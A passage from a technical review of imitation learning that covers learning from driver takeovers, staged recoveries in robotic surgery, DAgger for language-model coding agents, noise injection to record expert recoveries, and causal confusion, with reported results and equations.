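The scorer learned from two signals. Across the data, training raised the score of whichever candidate lay closest to the path that the car really took, with only a tenth of the usual weight in the six seconds before a takeover. In those six seconds, training also pushed the score of the recorded path below that of the alternatives, using the loss

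$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,s(\tau^*)-\tilde{s}}\right)$$

where s(τ*) is the recorded path's score and s̃ is a kind of average over the alternatives. So a takeover counts as evidence against what the car was doing, but it doesn't tell the scorer which alternative was right. The scorer has to work that out from how people and the model drive in similar scenes.

Finally, the researchers retrained the planning part of the driving model. They replaced a recorded path with the scorer's highest-rated path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the new path scored clearly higher. In a sample of training batches, they replaced about 34% of the paths in that window.

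They tested the results in closed loop, on photorealistic reconstructions of takeover scenes that they had held back from training. Of these, 587 produced valid runs for every method:

| Scenario | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation of takeovers | Corrections moved earlier and scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
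| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation helped overall but made the model slightly worse in two of the five categories, by five scenes for cut-ins and one for obstacles. Cut-ins leave little time to react, so a late correction is probably a worse example there than at a junction.

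Larger shifts seem to have mattered most. The success rate was 75.25% when the candidates included only a half-second shift, and 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.48% (these runs used a slightly different set of valid scenes). But the rate fell to 73.23%, below direct imitation, when the researchers removed the altered versions of the model's own plans, so moving corrections earlier only helped when the scorer also had enough other options.

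When the researchers instead trained the scorer to prefer the recorded takeover path over the model's plans, the rate was 76.31%. This supports their view that a takeover is better evidence that the car was behaving badly than that everything in the log is good.

The test has some gaps. Other traffic followed its recorded path whatever the car did, so a driver behind could not react if the car braked earlier. The checks the researchers describe cover collisions and invalid output, but navigation was the most common reason for takeovers in the raw logs. All the scenes came from takeovers, so the results don't show whether the new model brakes more often when nothing is wrong.

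The method also has no explicit way to identify a needless takeover. It lowers the recorded path's score before every takeover, including needless ones by nervous drivers, and relies on the rest of the data to outweigh those errors.

### Inferring the cause of a takeover

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to infer why a driver took over. They assume that a driving policy usually fails because another road user did something the policy had rarely encountered in training. They therefore define the reason for a takeover as a particular road user's movement over a period ending when the driver took control.

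To find when the reason for a takeover began, the method uses a prediction model trained on the policy's own past experience. For each pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle in the log, the model generates 1,000 predictions of where it will be one second later. A movement counts as unfamiliar if the road user's real position has a probability below 0.01% under those predictions. The method treats each road user's first unfamiliar movement as the start of the reason. If no road user moved in an unfamiliar way, the method labels the takeover casual and discards it.

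The policy then trains in a simulator by reinforcement learning, with rewards for speed and progress and a penalty for collisions. In some episodes the pedestrian dashes out as recorded, while in others the pedestrian follows a normal behaviour model and probably won't dash out. This variation is meant to stop the policy from braking for every pedestrian.

Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 takeovers from Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking car cut in sharply. They trained on fewer than 5% of the cases and tested on all of them.

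| Training method | Rushing pedestrian or cyclist: passed / collided | Sharp cut-in: passed / collided |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded case | 55% / 45% | 58% / 42% |
| Reason placed at a random moment | 49% / 12% | 50% / 35% |
| DRARL | 82% / 0% | 81% / 6% |

In the remaining runs, the car got stuck. This happened in 39% of the pedestrian cases when the reason was placed at random, so that policy avoided many collisions by not moving. DRARL's policy still got stuck in 18% of them. Starting practice at the moment of takeover produced almost no improvement, because the decision that caused the problem came earlier, but starting as early as possible wasn't best either.

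These results suggest that knowing what triggered a takeover, and when, helps much more than replaying it. They also depend on a reward that penalizes collisions, which an imitator doesn't have. The policy needs that penalty to learn why the person identified by the inferred reason matters.

DRARL's definition of a reason leaves out much of what careful drivers do. Suppose the car approaches a parked bus at 50 km/h, and the supervisor brakes because someone might step out from behind it. Nobody does, and the bus stays parked, as the model predicted. DRARL would find no unfamiliar movement and discard the takeover as casual, although the supervisor had a good reason to brake.

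Zhou and colleagues' test of the filter could not reveal this problem, because it included no cases where a driver worried about something that never appeared. They treated 2,400 frames of normal driving as casual takeovers, and the method labelled 92.5% of them correctly. The figure rose to 99.7% when they counted only road users within 20 metres. These results measure how rarely the method assigns a reason to a takeover that had none. Some projects avoid guessing drivers' reasons by pairing takeovers with written explanations.

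### Staged recoveries in surgery

A surgical robot can't learn by making mistakes on patients, so researchers stage the mistakes on animal tissue. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, recorded the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and then cuts the duct and artery connected to the gallbladder. They used organs from 34 pigs, outside the body. The dataset has about 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, which start with the instruments in an unusual position, as if something had already gone wrong.

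Unlike DAgger, which collects the errors that the imitator makes, staging collects errors that the demonstrators thought of. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, recorded all the data, and one of them recorded 95% of the recoveries. The recoveries may not cover failures that the assistants didn't think of.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, used this type of data to train a robot that completed the clipping and cutting on all eight test pig gallbladders without human intervention. One model takes in the camera images and outputs an instruction in words, and another turns the instruction into movement. The first model also outputs a flag for whether something needs correcting (*SRT-H* project page, 2025). If the flag is on, the robot follows a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me" instead of the next step of the operation.

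The robot had to correct itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. In one case the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and in another it overshot its target. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports 95% accuracy for the flag and 70% for the corrective instruction, which is chosen from 18 possible movements. A wrong instruction is often harmless because the model checks again three seconds later and can choose another.

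Eight successes out of eight is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence. The system also had a DAgger stage, in which the researchers fine-tuned the instruction model on language corrections. The headline result therefore doesn't show how much the staged recoveries contributed.

The corrective instructions are in English, but they only describe better actions. "Move the left gripper closer to me" leaves out that the clip was about to close on the wrong tube and what would happen to a patient if it did.

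The recoveries also cover only errors that the robot can undo. To reuse the tissue, the demonstrators mostly worked with clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. A recovery therefore starts from a badly placed instrument, never from a duct already cut in the wrong place. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct, and wrong cuts may well be most likely in those organs.

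*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a learned policy that completed an appendix removal in three of four live rabbits, including the use of an instrument that burns through tissue. In the fourth, a safety controller stopped the robot arm before the policy could act. Correcting a policy after it has burned or cut tissue is too late to prevent the injury. The protection in this experiment included fixed limits that engineers had set outside the policy.

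### Corrections for language-model agents

DAgger is much easier to apply to an agent that fixes software bugs. The expert can be a larger language model, so fatigue doesn't limit how many steps it can label. An agent in a sandbox can also undo most of its bad edits, so μ is usually small.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models this way, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. At each turn, they randomly chose whether to run the student's action or the teacher's, and they reduced the teacher's share as training went on. They always stored the teacher's action as the one to copy. Mixing in the teacher's actions helped at the start, when a weak student on its own would often get stuck before reaching the later stages of a task.

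They measured the share of 466 real bugs that each model fixed, using tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning of successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
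| Student starts the run, teacher finishes it | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student does the whole run alone and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each word. DAgger's lead over it is about 17 or 18 bugs for each model. Chance could explain a gap this small in a single comparison, but the ranking was the same at both model sizes. The reinforcement learning used only 293 training tasks, against 2,338 for the others, so its low score is weaker evidence against the method.

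Li and colleagues also tested for covariate shift directly. They let the 4-billion-parameter student work on 100 tasks and measured how far its word probabilities were from the teacher's in the situations it reached. For the cloned student, the gap shrank from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then grew to about 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Further cloning thus made the student less like the teacher in the situations the student reached, as one would expect if the teacher's runs don't cover them.

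A correction can contain more here than in driving, because the teacher's action may include reasoning as well as a command. The student may therefore copy a stated reason along with the better action. None of these comparisons separates the effect of copying the reason from the effect of copying the action.

Li and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, sort the failed runs by main cause. Judging by its labels and the overall success rates, DAgger reduced edits to the wrong file from about 18% of all tasks under cloning to 14%, and broken code from about 15% to 11%. Plausible edits that didn't fix the bug rose from about 42% to 45%. The corrections seem to have made the student better at finding the right place to edit and writing code that runs, but no better at diagnosing the bug.

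## Perturbing the expert's actions to record recoveries

DAgger lets the imitator make mistakes to find the states where it needs help. Noise injection instead puts the expert into similar states. While the expert performs the task, a program adds a small disturbance to each action before the machine carries it out, but records the action the expert intended. The disturbance pushes the system off course and the expert steers back, so the record includes a recovery.

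In the reversing trailer example, a single disturbance reveals whether ξ is +1 or −1 in x_{t+1} = 1.1ξx_t + u_t, which perfect runs never showed. Suppose the disturbance pushes the trailer 1 mm off line. The expert's next action is −1.1 mm if ξ is +1, and +1.1 mm if ξ is −1.

### Noise that matches the imitator's errors

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, chose the noise to resemble the mistakes that the imitator was likely to make. Their method trains a first imitator on a few demonstrations and compares its actions with the expert's. The noise in the next batch of demonstrations then has the covariance matrix

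$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}$$

For a single action such as steering, this is the mean squared error, so an imitator that is typically 2° off leads to noise of about 2°. With several actions, the matrix also captures which errors tend to occur together. The designer can scale the noise up, since an imitator usually errs more in the states it reaches itself than in those the expert reaches.

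On four simulated walking and running figures, DART performed about as well as DAgger, and collecting its data was less hazardous. On Humanoid, the most complex figure, the expert earned only 5% less reward than usual when its actions were perturbed, while the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less than the expert.

Laskey and colleagues then had four people teach a robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. The robot succeeded 49% of the time after ordinary cloning and 79% after DART with three times the estimated noise variance. With six times the estimated variance, it succeeded 72% of the time. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the extra noise may also have made the task harder for people to demonstrate.

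### Noise of a fixed size

Laskey and colleagues also tried equal noise in every direction, without fitting it to the imitator, and got poor and unsafe policies. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that such noise can work well, which they explain in terms of stability.

In the version of stability they use, two runs that start slightly apart, or receive slightly different actions, come back together. The effect of each difference is at most its initial size times a fixed multiplier, and this limit shrinks by a constant factor every step. If the factor is 0.9 and the multiplier is 1, a 1 cm disturbance shrinks to at most about 3.5 mm after ten steps. If a new 1 cm error occurs at every step, the total effect never exceeds 10 cm. Even a reversing trailer can be stable in this sense, but only when a skilled driver is steering.

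The theorem about noise requires stability only while the expert is in control. It says that if half the demonstrations are ordinary and half are noisy, then

$$E_{\text{run}} \le \frac{C\,T}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{data}}$$

E_run is the expected squared distance between the imitator's run and the expert's, summed over T steps and capped at 1 per step. E_data is the squared error in predicting the expert's actions on the mixed data, σ is the size of the noise, and C depends on the system but not on T. The bound grows linearly with T, rather than like 2^T as in the worst case of Simchowitz and colleagues. The expert supplies all the data in one round, without seeing the imitator act.

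Random noise is enough because it affects the system the same way an imitator's errors do, through the actions. The noise therefore pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors would grow most, so the record has the most information about recovery there. In directions where the noise has little effect, the imitator's errors also do little harm.

The ordinary demonstrations are needed because, when there are many actions to disturb, the noisy runs almost never pass very close to the expert's undisturbed path. An imitator could then match every noisy run exactly and still act wrongly there.

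Zhang and colleagues compared adding fixed noise to the expert's actions with DAgger and DART on two simulated figures, using policies trained by reinforcement learning as experts. DAgger and DART used the same number of expert runs, split over five rounds. On HalfCheetah, a running figure, fixed noise did about as well as the other two methods once the noise was large enough. On Humanoid, it was more reliable than either. Zhang and colleagues think DAgger struggled on Humanoid because its early imitators produced poor runs, and DART because its noise was shaped too aggressively.

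On HalfCheetah, recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined the imitator's performance at high noise levels, because the imitator also had to fit the noise.

The size of the noise may explain much of the disagreement with Laskey and colleagues. They gave each action dimension a noise variance of 1, so a typical push across Humanoid's 17 dimensions has a size of about 4. Zhang and colleagues used pushes of 0.05 to 0.25. If the units were the same, the earlier noise was at least 16 times as large. Zhang and colleagues also tried several noise levels, and this tuning has to be repeated for each new task.

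### Committing to several actions at a time

For systems that are stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy trained to output action chunks from ordinary demonstrations alone keeps E_run to at most a constant times E_data, however long the run. Between observations, the system's own stability damps out earlier errors before the policy can react badly to them. The theorem also requires each chunk to come from a plan that would be stable in some model of the system, although the experiments worked without enforcing this.

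Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. On a simulated tool-hanging task, executing more of each action chunk helped more than predicting longer chunks. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, which has no such controller.

Stability may not be the main reason that chunking works in practice. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. These delayed policies don't commit to a sequence, yet they often did as well as chunking:

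| Simulated tasks | One action from the current view | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

An older observation can help because it comes from before the latest errors, so it looks more like the expert's data. It can also help because people pause. Someone opening a drawer may hold still for a moment at the handle, and a policy given only the current image can't determine how long it has already waited. On tasks where a fixed delay fell short, choosing the delay at random recovered most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues think this works like averaging several different predictors.

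Pauses can't explain Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result, because their expert was a program that acted only on the current state. But carrying out more of a chunk also means acting on older observations, so the result fits either account.

Acting on old information is dangerous in traffic. A chunk of 32 actions at 20 per second lasts 1.6 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres in that time. Chunking also adds no recoveries to the recorded data, though it makes them less necessary.

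### Pushing the expert towards danger

Random pushes mostly cancel out. If nothing corrected them, 100 random pushes of 1 cm would typically move a robot about 10 cm, while 100 pushes in the same direction would move it a metre. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) therefore deliberately pushes the expert towards danger.

The designer first defines the failure set, the states in which the harm has happened, such as a collision. A larger unsafe set contains the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. A car doing 50 km/h with a child 10 metres ahead is in the unsafe set, although it hasn't hit anyone yet.

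SAFE-GIL calculates a safety value V(s) for each state s, which is the closest the system will ever come to the failure set if the controller avoids it as well as possible under the worst possible disturbance. V is zero or negative in the unsafe set. During each demonstration, the program pushes the system in whichever direction lowers V fastest, with a random strength up to a limit.

In a simulation of a wheeled robot steering around obstacles, raising the limit from 20% to 60% of the robot's steering range reduced the imitator's collision rate from 19% to 7%. On its safe runs, the cost function, which measures things like distance from the goal, rose by about 6%. Random noise and DART did not make the imitator safer on this task. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a figure ran, not how often it hit something, so these results don't contradict theirs.

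Ciftci and colleagues also had a person fly a small drone between obstacles while the program disturbed the controls. They tested the imitators in four layouts, two of them new. The imitator trained on ordinary demonstrations crashed in 11 of 20 flights, and the one trained with SAFE-GIL crashed in none of its 20. With so few flights, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

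The exact calculation becomes impractical when the state has more than five or six dimensions. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) replaces it with a search in a simulator. The program tries hundreds of action sequences from each state, finds the ones that stay furthest from the obstacles, and pushes the expert the opposite way. After 80 demonstrations, a simulated four-legged robot still collided in about 25% of runs, which was better than ordinary cloning.

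Both methods need the designer to know what the expert is avoiding. If the designer of a driving system listed only visible obstacles, the program would push the car towards the parked bus, and the driver's recoveries would teach the imitator to keep its distance from buses, without accounting for the hidden pedestrian. Even when the designer gets the failure set right, the training data contain only states and the expert's actions. V, which measures how close each state is to disaster, guides the disturbances but is not given to the imitator.

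### Recoveries that nobody performed

Several 2026 methods avoid disturbing the expert by constructing recoveries afterwards. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) starts from recorded takeovers. It estimates the policy's typical error by comparing its planned actions with the expert's, and by running it in a simulator while partly guiding it along the expert's path. It then adds robot positions to the data that are off the recorded path by about that error, and a simple controller calculates a smooth path back from each one.

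They tested this on a simulated three-link arm that had to reach a target among obstacles. Cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time, five rounds of takeovers raised this to 87.3%, and adding the constructed recoveries raised it to 89.3%. The best fixed noise level gave 89.2%, so calibration mainly removed the need to search for that level. The best level also changed during training, from 8–16 times the robot's typical step in the first round to 2–4 times by the fourth.

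On a harder task, reaching an engine lever in a cramped space, the success rate was about 57% after one round of takeovers and 69% when the constructed recoveries were added. After a second round, it was 58% without the recoveries and 63% with them, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The expert in both tasks was a planning program.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, use only the original demonstrations. During training, they alter the robot's reading of its own joint positions, as if the robot had drifted. The policy plans 20 steps ahead, and when the readings are altered, only the last ten steps must match the demonstration. The first ten are unconstrained, so the policy can work out a way back. Ordinary noise augmentation requires all 20 steps to match, so it mostly teaches the policy to ignore the drift.

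Across 51 simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate of six kinds of policy by 7 to 12 percentage points. A transformer policy went from 57.4% to 67.7%, while ordinary noise augmentation raised it to 59.3%. But these figures use the best setting for each task, measured over 50 attempts. If Park and Lee chose the settings on those same attempts, luck accounts for part of the gain. At a true success rate of 60%, picking the better of two equally good settings would add about 4 points to the measured rate on average.

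*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) takes this furthest. It describes learning which observations and actions occur together in the demonstrations, then generating new pairs. None of these methods involves asking the expert what to do in the altered states. They assume that returning to the demonstrated path is right, which may be false if something blocks the way or the safest response is to stop.

### How far the recoveries reach

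Noise adds only states near the expert's path. If the driver's speed beside a bus then varies around 20 km/h with a standard deviation of about 2 km/h, 50 km/h is 15 standard deviations away. The imitator can learn from the noisy drives to hold its speed near 20 km/h, but the log will still contain no pass at 50 km/h.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the expert's actions change smoothly with the state. A driver who eases off gently until a cyclist comes within 2 metres, then brakes hard, violates this assumption. If the noise never brings the car within 2 metres of the cyclist, the record contains no hard braking.

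Stronger disturbances produce recoveries from further off course, but at some point the expert can no longer recover. Ciftci and colleagues warn of this and suggest using a safety filter during data collection, a program that overrides the controls at the last moment. In a simulator, a failed recovery hurts no one. On a public road, SAFE-GIL would mean steering a car towards people to record how the driver avoids them, and in an operating theatre, pushing a surgeon's instrument towards an artery. Even mild random noise is hard to justify in either setting. Engineers face a similar problem when they want to add test signals to a running industrial plant.

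A recovery also gives little information about what the expert was recovering from. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road steers back, whether the edge is a kerb or a cliff. The driver may steer back harder from the cliff, and an imitator can copy that difference if it can see which edge is which. But the driver could also steer harder because the road was slippery or because they noticed the drift late.

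## Cues that predict the expert's action without causing it

An imitator can match the expert on almost every recorded frame while relying on a cue that predicts the expert's action in the data but doesn't cause it. This is called causal confusion. A typical symptom is that the imitator performs worse when given more information.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two imitators learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the second sees the same view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's braking well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

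In the recordings, the light almost perfectly indicates whether the driver is braking, and it is much easier to spot than a pedestrian. On the road, the imitator brakes only if the light is already on, but the light comes on only when the imitator brakes, so the imitator never starts braking.

De Haan and colleagues added a similar misleading cue to five simulated tasks: a car that has to climb a hill (MountainCar), a hopping leg (Hopper) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the imitator could also see the previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. Imitators that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator that saw the number had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but a worse score in the game.

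*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a larger scale, with recordings of people playing 15 Atari games. Ordinary cloning scored lower in all 15 when the number was on the screen. The drop in score ranged from 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack, with a median of about 26%.

Such cues can occur without researchers adding them. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a study by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's recent positions predicted the held-out data better than one without them. But the second policy drove almost twice as far, needed fewer than half as many interventions (1.3 against 2.9) and had about half as many collisions (3.4 against 6.5), although the collision counts varied widely.

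### Trying out the possible causes

De Haan and colleagues also proposed a remedy. Suppose the imitator's input consists of n separate features, such as the position of a pedestrian and the state of the brake light. Each feature either influences the expert or doesn't, which gives 2^n candidate causal graphs. A list G of ones and zeros describes each candidate, with a one for every feature that counts as a cause. A single network learns a policy for all of them:

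$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([\,X \odot G,\; G\,]\big)$$

The product X ⊙ G sets a feature to zero wherever its entry in G is zero. The network also receives G, which identifies the hidden features. Training draws G at random, so the trained network can act on any subset of the features.

The next stage chooses among these policies by intervention, which means running them and observing the results. In one version, the program runs policies with different lists G and records the total reward of each run. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature contributes to the reward, and later runs are more likely to include the features that raised it. In the other version, the expert labels the states on which the candidate policies disagree most.

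The recordings alone can't replace this stage. Standard causal discovery methods check whether a feature still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In a predictable system, the previous state and action already determine the next state, so even a true cause seems to add nothing. In MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information after this adjustment, while the misleading cue carried 0.027.

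On MountainCar and Hopper, choosing by reward identified the right features after tens of runs. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that were meant to vary independently. Choosing by reward then did as well on Pong and UpNDown as an imitator that used the same compression but never saw the misleading number. Expert labels helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

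The features also need to be properly separated. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs together lowered the score from −137 to −145 with rewards and from −140 to −165 with expert labels (higher is better).

Choosing a policy by reward also requires running the wrong ones. To find out that a car shouldn't rely on its brake light, the method has to run a policy that does, with a reward that penalises the resulting collision. A simulator makes this possible, but someone still has to specify what counts as harm.

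### Stopped cars and repeated actions

Driving policies usually receive the car's speed as an input. In recorded driving, a stationary car is almost always still stationary a twentieth of a second later, so a policy can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Such a policy stops at a red light and then fails to start again when the light turns green. This is the inertia problem, which Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, trace to a 2019 study of driving by Codevilla and colleagues.

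In the closely related copycat problem, the imitator repeats its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a recording in which a driver waits at a red light and sets off on green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong at only one step, when the light changes. Even if the policy isn't given the last action, it can often infer it by comparing two consecutive images.

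Wen and colleagues tested whether imitators copy their previous actions on six tasks with simulated bodies. They hid the velocities and gave the imitator two consecutive snapshots of the joint positions. They then trained another network to predict each action from the nine before it. If the imitator was copying, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were on all six tasks. On Hopper, the prediction error for the imitator was one-eighth of the error for the expert.

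Imitators with a stronger tendency to repeat actions tended to earn lower rewards. One walking figure fell because it kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it. Some running figures never moved from their starting position, like the car that stays at the green light.

The history also contains useful information, so removing it is not a good solution. On five of the six tasks, an imitator given two snapshots scored higher than an imitator given one.

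Wen and colleagues instead trained two networks against each other. The first turns the snapshots into a summary for choosing the current action. The second is trained to recover the previous action from that summary, and the first is trained to prevent this. The second also receives the correct current action, so the summary can keep any information that the two actions share. A penalty also limits how much information the summary can carry.

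| Task | One snapshot | Two snapshots | De Haan and colleagues' remedy | Wen and colleagues' remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | could not run | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 714 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 145 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | could not run | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −68 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 474 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

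The remedy helped on every task, but on Humanoid the imitator still performed far below the expert. DAgger did better on all six tasks, but used 1,000 expert labels on most of them and 500,000 on Humanoid.

Held-out error was a poor predictor of reward here too. On Hopper, a version of the remedy without the information penalty had about ten times the error of ordinary cloning in predicting the expert's next action but earned more than twice the reward.

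### Why a careful expert makes this worse

A careful driver brakes early and gently, then holds the pedal steady, so the last action nearly always predicts the next one. Suppose the driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the policy makes 20 decisions a second. A policy that copies the last action is wrong once in those 600 decisions, when the light changes and the driver moves off. A policy that relies on the traffic light but misreads it in 1% of frames is wrong about six times. Training that minimises average error therefore favours copying the last action, even though that policy gets the only important decision wrong.

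In stop-and-go traffic, a driver might switch pedals once a second in response to the car in front. A policy that copied the driver's previous action would then be wrong about 30 times in half a minute, so it would gain much more from using the view of the road.

A careful expert's record can also leave the true cause undetermined, however long it is. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, show this for a linear policy, using the example of a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The same argument applies to a log in which every parked bus has its hazard lights on. Let b be 1 if there is a bus and h be 1 if there are hazard lights, and suppose the driver slows by 30 km/h for each bus. The rule

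$$\text{reduction in speed} = w_1 b + w_2 h$$

fits every pass as long as w₁ + w₂ = 30. With w₁ = 30 and w₂ = 0, the car slows for any bus. With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 30, it drives past a bus at full speed if the lights are off. Another 10,000 passes of the same kind would not favour either rule.

Scenes with buses whose lights are off, or with flashing vehicles that the driver passes without slowing, would help show whether the driver slows for the bus or for its flashing lights. But a careful driver probably slows for a flashing delivery van too, so the second kind of scene will be rare. When people respond to every warning sign, an imitator has few examples from which to learn which signs matter.

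### Confusion about causes, or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that policies latch on to their own previous actions, but reject the causal explanation. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder, because they influence both what the imitator sees now and what the expert does now. Spencer and colleagues reply that the previous state and action were fully recorded in those experiments. In that case, they argue,

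$$P(a_t \mid do(s_t)) = P(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The left side is how the expert would act if someone placed them in state s_t, and the right side is how the expert acts when that state arises naturally. If the two are equal, ordinary cloning should learn the right rule from unlimited data that covers every state. On this view, the failures are ordinary covariate shift caused by too little data or too limited a model, and made worse because the imitator's own past actions are among its inputs.

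Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the table, ε is again the error rate in the expert's states, T is the number of steps, and μ is the recoverability parameter.

| Regime | Is the expert's rule among the candidate policies? | Does the expert visit the states the imitator reaches? | Extra cost of cloning | What is enough to avoid compounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
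| Easy | Yes | Not required | Can fall to zero | More demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least 1/C times as often | At most the smaller of TCμε and T²ε | The demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to T²ε | An expert who labels the imitator's states |

If the imitator spends 10% of its time in situations where the expert spends 1%, C is at least 10. Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE for the Goldilocks regime. One version runs the imitator in a simulator, estimates which recorded states the imitator visits more often than the expert did, and gives those examples more weight in training. If the estimates are accurate, the imitator does worse than the expert by at most about μTε.

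Their evidence is that plain cloning does well on seven standard simulated tasks. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah, against the expert's 4,487, and 3,258 on Hopper, against 3,554. It was weakest relative to the expert on Ant, at 3,353 against 4,186. They also report reasonable results from repeating some earlier experiments, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with stronger optimisation and different model types.

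Weak training probably isn't the whole explanation. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned their models' settings and still found that the number on the screen lowered cloning's score in all 15 games. Their comparison doesn't show whether much more data would have closed the gap.

Spencer and colleagues have the better case on terminology, at least for these experiments. But their defence of cloning depends on data that cover every state, and the driver's log has no full-speed passes beside a bus, so C is infinite for any imitator that passes a bus at full speed. The problem therefore belongs to the hard regime, unless the candidate policies include the driver's own rule and training finds it. Spencer and colleagues also accept that imitators would fail even with unlimited data if the record lacked a factor the expert saw.

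In November 2026, Guo and colleagues described a case in which, they argue, more data can't help. They start with a large robot policy that stays fixed and train a small module to correct it. When an operator takes over, the module learns the difference between the operator's action a_h and the action a_b that the fixed policy intended:

$$\Delta^* = a_h - a_b$$

Showing a_b to the module seems natural, but a_b is then both an input and part of the answer. If the module outputs Δ, the robot's action is f = a_b + Δ, and the module's error is

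$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = f - a_h$$

A policy f that tries to copy the operator directly has this same error. The two training problems therefore have matching solutions, and the best module cancels the fixed policy's action and substitutes its own version of the operator's action. Guo and colleagues contrast this with the inertia and copycat problems, where the misleading input only happens to predict the answer. Here, copying the input is part of the exact optimum, however much data there is.

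They tested this in a simulation where a robot places a thermal pad on a target. The fixed policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. With a correction module that couldn't see a_b, the rate rose to 95.0%, but with one that could, it fell to 40.0%. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target and made small adjustments until time ran out. These percentages imply at least 40 runs per version. With only 40, chance could explain the drop from 57.5% to 40.0%, but not the gap between 95.0% and 40.0%.

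The theorem applies to correction modules but not to ordinary cloning, where the previous action isn't part of the target output in this way. It also doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues, because a large enough module with unlimited takeovers would learn the operator's action correctly, and cancelling the fixed policy would do no harm in those states. The module failed because it was small and had to learn a whole skill from a few takeovers.

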